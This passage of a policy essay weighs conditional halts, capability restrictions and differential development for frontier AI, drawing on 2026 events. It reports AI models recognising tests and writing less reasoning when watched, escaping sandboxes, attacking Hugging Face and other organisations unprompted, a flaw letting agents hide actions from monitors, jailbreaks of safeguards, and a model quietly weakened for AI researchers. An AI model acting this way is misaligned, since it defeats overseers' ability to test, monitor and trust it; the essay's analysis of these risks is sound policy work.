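This problem affected the assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. Testers also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Astra wrote much less when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe.

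The earlier arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a test would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models that don't recognise it, but none that do. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time, it catches 40 per cent of them, and the policy loses half its protection. The assumption that the test catches none of the models that recognise it is pessimistic, because such a model won't necessarily hide anything. Testers can also disguise their tests or watch how a model behaves in ordinary use. But an auditor who doesn't know the detection rate can't say how reassuring a pass is.

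Tests can also become too easy. METR times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not measure reliably above that level. A halt set to trigger at eight hours would still have worked, but one set at 100 hours would not, because the test could not distinguish a model at 20 hours from one at 200. Developers can write harder tasks, but they must do so faster than the models improve.

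If evidence of danger triggers a halt, companies have a reason not to look for it. Westover expects a deployment halt to discourage companies from releasing models and from running tests in which a model might do something terrible. People could then feel safer while knowing less about what the best models can do.

Mandatory outside testing is the natural reply. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. But thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't provided all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits will have any effect unless somebody specifies what happens after a bad result.

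### Who has to prove what

Much of the precautionary principle's appeal comes from cases like asbestos, in which officials waited too long for proof of danger. A policy that allows AI development until a test reveals danger may repeat that mistake. It makes the people who fear a catastrophe produce the evidence, which the Wingspread statement was meant to prevent. It also seems to conflict with Steel's Meta-Precautionary Principle, under which uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason for inaction.

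The objection is strongest when the trigger is actual harm, and weaker when it is something a model is able to do. A test showing that a model could copy itself to other computers doesn't prove that it ever would, so a developer that stopped at that point would be acting well before it had proof. How precautionary a conditional halt is therefore depends on how much evidence it requires. Westover thinks the Hugging Face attack and other security failures are already enough evidence that continuing at full speed is unsafe. If he is right, a sensible trigger would already have led to a slowdown.

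Requiring a safety case moves the burden of proof to the developer. According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a sufficiently capable model is safe. An honest auditor might therefore reject every such model, which would turn the conditional halt into an indefinite pause on frontier development. He thinks it more likely that auditors would face great pressure to let development continue and would approve dangerous models on the basis of confusing arguments, so companies would carry on as before with a certificate of safety.

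He also lists a smaller concern about the opposite failure, that auditors could hold models back for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary take the lead. The debate in *Pause For Thought* raised a similar possibility, and one participant pointed out that some moratoria meant to be temporary had become permanent. If that happened, a halt that passed the consistency test when it began would no longer pass it.

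A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by resuming after a fixed time instead of after a successful safety case. But the danger could remain when that time is up, so the developer would need to be fairly sure that it could fix the problem by then.

### What happened to the promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

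This added a second condition to the trigger. Anthropic would have to find its safeguards inadequate and also be far enough ahead. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the second condition could prevent a halt even when the danger was clear. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's safety framework now allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

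There is a reasonable argument for these exceptions, since a halt might increase the danger if it lets a careless developer overtake the most careful one. But a promise with such an exception gives little protection in a close race, when people need it most. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would address this by having competitors stop together, which neither company can arrange alone.

The two companies also disagreed about who should decide. Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

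### OpenAI's halts in August and September

OpenAI was the first to face a real case. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A halt that depended on OpenAI noticing the problem would have started at least a week after the damage began.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework for dangerous capabilities. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Of the 2026 halts, this came closest to the original idea, because the threshold predated the model and OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had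 crossed it.

Eleven days later OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, says the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Accounts differ on what caused the pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links it to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a computing environment designed to isolate it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites concerns about security and alignment. Rodriguez describes the delay to the largest run as a response to Astra's skill at hacking. Both the escape and the threshold probably played some part.

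OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with its most advanced cyber features restricted. Reaching the highest danger level led to a delay of a few weeks and some added safeguards. The framework, as OpenAI revised it in 2025, required adequate safeguards at that level rather than a lasting halt. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Astra's safeguards were adequate, because the testers could not tell whether the model was safe.

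About three weeks after the large training run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links this pause to a different problem, agents probing government websites. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

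The condition for resuming was more concrete this time. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. It said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but a route that is difficult to exploit could still exist.

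OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. This halt followed a test rather than an incident, although OpenAI had apparently not announced beforehand what result would stop a release.

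### Anthropic's halts

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Another delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*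 (UA.News, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company has moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 other employees.

The halts compare as follows:

| Halt | Immediate cause | Threshold set beforehand? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on Astra work, August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Yes | Not announced |
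| OpenAI's training pause, August | Sandbox escape and concern about Astra | Partly | Two weeks, with the largest run delayed until 28 August |
| Anthropic's evaluation and training pauses, summer | Followed breaches of three organisations | No | Several weeks for training |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | Model reached the internet | No | 11 days |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Apparently not | Open-ended |
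| Anthropic's pretraining delay | New internal standard | No | At least six weeks |

Most of these halts were improvised, but they can still be useful, because an incident provides stronger evidence than a laboratory test and can lead to repairs. However, stopping after an incident protects people only if early incidents are small. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but far from a catastrophe. A sufficiently capable model might cause a catastrophe without making a minor mistake first.

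### What the halts cost and what they gained

Neither company has published a full account of what it lost by halting. OpenAI lost several weeks of some kinds of training and an October release. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Amodei had also said that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June probably used up much of a several-month lead.

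The pretraining delay looks less damaging. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued, which recovers some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise isn't good evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

It also gained little time. The AI Futures Project, which favours a much stronger slowdown, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The model's median estimate was a delay of only two or three days in dangerous capabilities, which the group thought was slightly too low. If a complete six-week stop would have delayed them by six weeks, the narrower measure achieved about 5 to 7 per cent of that. Anthropic might also reduce the risk by improving its security, which these figures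 don't count.

The same numbers make the delay easy to defend against the paralysis objection. If it postponed superintelligence by three days, and superintelligence would have prevented all 170,000 daily deaths, the delay would lead to about half a million deaths. Even a six-week delay would lead to around 7 million, far below a threshold of 100 million. Every completed halt in the table passes the consistency test by this measure, mainly because each was short.

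### Checking a halt from outside

Someone also has to confirm that a conditional halt took place and that the developer met the condition for resuming. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported in October.

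Anthropic's delay is harder still to check. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for something else until January. The prospectus, filed in October, is some evidence against this, because it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Even so, Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

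Amodei doesn't want to leave such decisions to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the model posed an unacceptable risk. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei never explains how he would recognise that point.

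### Triggers that do not require proof of danger

Two proposals from November 2026 would avoid some of the problems with testing for danger directly.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of general ability until people could understand and monitor AI better. The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would have to stop at the limit even if nobody had shown that their models were dangerous.

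A limit on perplexity puts more of the burden of proof on developers, and it may be harder for a model to hide an ability that improves every prediction it makes. But Mint's *Explained* reports several weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. And chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

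The condition for resuming is vaguer than the trigger. Pachocki's example of such a condition was a better method of monitoring a model's reasoning than those now used. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Rival companies would have to accept the same limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

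Under Amodei's proposal, a developer that produced a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. A gain in ability would trigger the wait, and by default it would end on a set date, so nobody would have to prove that the model is dangerous or safe. Developers could evade the rule mainly by labeling capabilities research as safety work.

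Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap between the 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to commercial pressure. Lifland estimates that two weeks would still make some difference if Anthropic applied the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
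|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are median results with high uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer period generously assume that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The results suggest that developers could gain much more time by applying a modest rule to every model than by postponing one training run. A five-month delay could still lead to about 26 million deaths if it postponed superintelligence by five months and superintelligence would have prevented nearly all deaths. That is well below a threshold of 100 million, although an agency that kept extending the waiting period could eventually exceed it.

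## Restricting particular dangerous capabilities

A capability restriction withholds only a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas a halt holds back the whole model, including its harmless uses. Under a restriction, people could still get help with a tax return, so it should delay far fewer of AI's benefits than a long pause would. But this works only if developers can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones, and the two overlap a lot in computer security and biology.

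### Four places to set a limit

The earliest step developers can take is to leave material out of the training data, such as papers on how viruses become more infectious. A model trained without these papers can provide less information that anyone could misuse, even if the developer later publishes its weights. But it is also less helpful to a vaccine researcher, and the developer can't make an exception for her without further training.

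Leaving documents out of the training data doesn't remove abilities that come from general understanding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this, yet the strongest ones outperformed specialised protein models. Computer security skills are even harder to restrict this way, because a model that understands software well enough to write it can also find flaws in it.

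A developer can instead train the finished model to refuse certain requests, though the model keeps the underlying ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get forbidden hacking help out of it, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this safeguard. Refusals also affect people with good reasons for asking. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

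Filters restrict a model while people are using it. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. In Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. At launch in June 2026, the filter rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biochemist would have got the older model most of the time.

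Anthropic knew that many of the blocked requests were harmless. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being dangerous, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A filter can be very accurate by ordinary standards and still block many legitimate requests at the margin. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests about security are malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 per cent of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

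Filters also let some dangerous requests through. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a method that would disable its safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and didn't find one. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak.

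Finally, a developer can reserve the full ability for users it has vetted. Those users avoid the refusals and false alarms, but everyone else must apply and wait, or go without. Developers have disagreed about how many people to admit. In April 2026, OpenAI was offering a security model to thousands of verified defenders, while Anthropic had limited its more powerful Mythos model to 11 organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Vetting doesn't stop an approved user from misusing the model, or a thief from stealing it.

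### The public and restricted versions

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several of these methods. Each sells the public a more restricted version of a model that a few trusted customers can use more freely.

| Version | Users at launch | Advanced security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, general release | Ordinary customers | Reviews and patches code, but refuses to write exploits |
| GPT-6 Astra, full access | A small group of testers | Allowed |
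| Claude Fable 5 | Ordinary customers | Passed to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers | Allowed |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version of Astra refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits, which only demonstrate that an attack is possible. Defenders also write these to find out whether a flaw is serious and whether a patch has fixed it.

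OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would affect defenders. It expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company wouldn't name them. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also has a commercial reason to do this, since Fortune reports that it regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

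OpenAI had already made a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vetted defenders in August. It can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) and combine exploits into a longer attack. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* says OpenAI designed it to refuse fewer requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI justified the release in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* by arguing that defenders needed such tools before attackers could use AI at scale.

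Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic can lift the safeguards separately, so it planned a version for selected biologists that would answer questions about biology and chemistry but still block hacking. In September, the company kept the two-version design for the models' successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026).

The arrangement broke down three days after the June launch. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Defenders using Mythos 5 lost access too, although the reported problem was with Fable's filters. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos from 26 June, and Fable returned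 on 1 July.

Anthropic said that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit in the report. This is the company's own account, and it had a large stake in the dispute. If that account is right, the government withdrew a defensive tool to prevent attackers from doing something they could already do.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which hinders programmers who have nothing to do with hacking.

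### When a restriction leaves defenders exposed

Attackers and defenders in computer security share skills, which creates a small version of the paralysis objection. Suppose a version of the precautionary principle requires developers to restrict an ability if there is good evidence that it could help someone shut down hospitals. Astra's ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected software would qualify. But if a hospital's security staff can't use Astra, they may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds with another model and uses to shut the hospital down. If the evidence for this risk is equally good, the principle also counts against the restriction.

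The result depends on which models attackers can already get. While no attacker has a model as good as Astra, withholding it from the public keeps attackers from using it. Defenders lose some help but face roughly the same threat as before. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, the restriction mostly handicaps defenders. The same restriction can therefore pass the consistency test when a developer introduces it and fail a year later.

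Vetted access is the usual remedy, and it helps, but large organisations will find it easier to qualify. A small hospital may have nobody with the time to apply, and volunteers maintain some of the software that large companies rely on. If the developer admits them all, someone is more likely to misuse the model or lose control of an account.

The more a dangerous capability overlaps with useful ones, the harder it is to restrict. Anthropic's filter treats finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because defenders do it all the time, and blocks it along with clearly harmful requests. A better classifier could make fewer mistakes about obviously innocent requests, but it can't tell an attacker from a defender if both would ask the same question in the same words. The developer has to vet users to tell the two apart.

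### Biological weapons

In biology, a restriction is less likely to expose defenders to the attack it is meant to prevent, because most biologists who lose access are working on disease rather than racing to find a weakness before an attacker does. But the loss to medicine could be large. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its protein designers complete parts of the drug design process about ten times faster. If other scientists could make similar gains, a filter that reroutes most biology questions to Opus 4.8 would hold back a lot of useful research, although Opus 4.8 would still help with some of it.

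The case for the filter depends on whether a model would make a dangerous project more likely to succeed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

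Four people in the first group (5.2 per cent) and five in the second (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is easily explained by chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping.

This is reassuring, but not conclusive. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. By pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have had no effect or might have helped quite a lot.

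Language models seem to help people more with answering questions or writing code than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and Hong and colleagues think a novice may not recognise when a model's advice is wrong.

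A weak effect on novices is little evidence of what a skilled team could do. Skilled teams were Anthropic's main concern in 2026. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for help with creating novel chemical or biological weapons.

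The two findings are compatible, since they concern different people and models about a year apart. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But the kinds of evidence differ, because Hong's team ran a blinded experiment and published the numbers, while Anthropic was judging its own product and had to estimate what a hostile group might do with it.

The precautionary principle wouldn't yet support the biology filter if it required experimental proof, but it might if it required only a plausible route to 100 million deaths, with some evidence for each step. The filter would probably pass the consistency test under that weaker version, because vetted researchers could keep using the full model and everyone else could use Opus 4.8. The resulting delays to medicine would have to be very long to cause 100 million deaths. They would be a stronger objection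 if Anthropic were slow to approve researchers, or if the next pandemic arrived while most people working on a vaccine were still waiting for access.

### How long a restriction protects

A developer can't enforce a filter or check users' identities once people run the model on their own computers. It can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. A restriction on a closed model therefore protects people only until attackers can get the same ability from an open-weight model, a stolen copy of the closed one, or a model they build themselves.

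In July 2026, AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released about seven months earlier on the simulated attacks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

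OpenAI released a version of Astra in September 2026. If the same gap applied to it, an open-weight model would match that version between January and April 2027. AISI doesn't make this prediction, and warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later evaluation suggests that they didn't do so immediately. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was better at offensive hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block such work at all.

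The estimate could also be too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which were also cheaper to run. One simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may not need the best model. But the simulated networks had no human defenders, so all the models might do worse against a real target.

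A few months can be valuable if defenders use them, because a flaw they have fixed stays fixed when the restriction ends. Suppose that vetted defenders find and repair 10 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month. These invented figures show how much they would repair before attackers caught up, and what would happen if the developer doubled the rate by admitting more defenders:

| Months before attackers catch up | Repaired at 10% a month | Repaired at 20% a month |
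|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 59% |
| 7 | 52% | 79% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |

In this example, a developer that gives more defenders access to the model gets almost as much done in four months as a more cautious one does in ten. Keeping the access list very short therefore wastes much of the time the restriction provides. But a longer list may shorten that time, because more people could leak or misuse the model.

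Governments could extend the protection by limiting open-weight releases. According to AISI, open weights let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and carry out safety research that requires the weights. Limits would take away those benefits, but a mistaken release can't be reversed. Developers can also make it harder for others to copy their models' abilities. Fable's filters screen for attempts to train a competing model on its answers, which Anthropic says could spread advanced abilities without safeguards.

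### Restricting AI sector by sector

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a formal case for restricting a technology in some sectors and not others. In its model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case a disaster occurs at some unknown time and some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The harm is proportional to how productive the new technology is.

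The longer people wait without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming. If a sector's damages after a disaster would be at least as large as its output, it should adopt the new technology only when:

α·Qn − Qo > μ·λ·η × [ Qo / (ρ − go) + (δ − α)·Qn / (ρ − gn) ]

Qo and Qn are the quality of the old and new technologies, and go and gn are their rates of improvement. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it would do there. The left-hand side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is how quickly a disaster would arrive if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket contains the lifetime loss from being stuck, with future years discounted at the rate ρ.

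Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, a 50 per cent chance of being stuck, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Putting their figures into the condition gives these approximate waiting times:

| Yearly improvement in the new technology | Least harmful sector | Most harmful sector |
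|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 59 years |

Faster progress leads to earlier adoption in the safest sector and later adoption in the most dangerous one. Being stuck with a harmful technology is worse if it's rapidly becoming more powerful. Delay also matters less when progress is fast, because most of the benefits lie in the future.

Private companies would adopt the technology too soon, because they ignore some of the harm to other people. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, because spreading disinformation, for instance, could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on the technology can slow everyone down but can't correct the order. Separate taxes for each sector can correct it, but regulators need to know a lot about each sector to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler rule they call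 a regulatory sandbox, which lets safer sectors adopt freely and makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, provided that companies in every sector ignore part of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports the general idea of a narrow restriction, but several of its assumptions are doubtful for AI. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, as Bostrom expects researchers to do with AGI, a ban could delay the evidence that would justify ending the ban. The model also rules out growth faster than the discount rate, which is 4 per cent in the example, but much of the argument about superintelligence concerns far faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and acknowledge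 that faster adoption could be better if regulation can prevent misuse directly.

More importantly, damage in the model occurs only in sectors that have adopted the technology. The model fits problems like AI harming schoolchildren's education, which banning AI from schools could prevent. But a hospital that bans AI can still suffer an AI cyberattack, and criminals won't obey a waiting period. A ban on one use does even less if the system itself might escape control, since it could cause harm far from the sector that adopted it.

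### Loss of control

OpenAI distinguishes between people misusing Astra and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody requested. Vetting users addresses only the first problem, because the second can arise with a trusted user or during development, before there are any users. The attack on Hugging Face happened in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it.

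Apart from data exclusion, the methods in this section control access to an ability the model still has. The public can't use Anthropic's Fable 5 for hacking, but the same model can hack when Anthropic lifts the filters for Mythos customers. If the model acted against its developer's wishes, a filter might catch it, but only if the developer had applied the filter to the model's own actions and the filter still worked when the model tried to evade it.

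Developers are adding this kind of protection. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, and can automatically stop a task that looks unauthorised. It also ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated a hacking evaluation, and Astra never did. This is an improvement, but the result is harder to trust because Astra can recognise some tests. OpenAI says that monitoring can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

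Removing the abilities that make loss of control possible would be much harder than removing knowledge about viruses. A system would need to plan, write software and understand people to escape human control, and customers want it to do all three. A developer that weakened those abilities enough to make the system safe would have a less capable general model, which is also the aim of a frontier pause.

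A restriction on AI research addresses the problem more directly, because it could slow the creation of more powerful systems. Anthropic tried a version of this with Fable 5, which it originally made less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, without telling them. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that after protests, Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible and pass those requests to Opus 4.8. But filtering customers' requests doesn't stop a developer from using its own best model to build the next one, and a frontier company could lose control of a system before releasing it to customers.

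## Speeding up defensive and beneficial technology

Frontier pauses, conditional halts and capability restrictions all hold back some AI development. Differential development changes the order in which technologies arrive, which a government can do just by speeding up the protective ones. A government can fund better vaccines without making anyone stop work, so the paralysis objection seems hard to apply. But defensive research can also help attackers, and a defence may arrive too late to be useful.

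### From Bostrom to defensive accelerationism

Bostrom proposed differential development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. He wrote that imperfect rules might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that one breach could be fatal with tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild. Governments have some influence over timing, so he wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biotechnology, they would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and hold back biological weapons for as long as possible.

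In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reprints the passage and finds it too dismissive of bans. He points out that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop, although no law banned them.

Later authors have put different weight on delaying dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) recommends considering both and describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the damage it can do without changing it, as a vaccine does with a virus. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk,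 as solar power does. The paper first called the approach a principle, but a revised version presents it as one way to generate options, which officials would then have to assess more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also uses a different name for the approach.

Sandberg, one of the co-authors, relies mainly on advancing defensive and beneficial technology in his later solo chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. He reviews attempts to ban or control technologies from margarine to blinding lasers and finds that none was completely effective. He concludes that bans work best when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when a single body can decide and enforce. Frontier AI meets only the first of these conditions.

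Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of speeding up defensive and beneficial technology. His essay "My techno-optimism", which 80,000 Hours dates to late 2023, responded to people who wanted to accelerate technology in general. He called his alternative d/acc and, according to Unchained, said the "d" could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His follow-up, published in English as Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, keeps all three meanings and adds "democratic".

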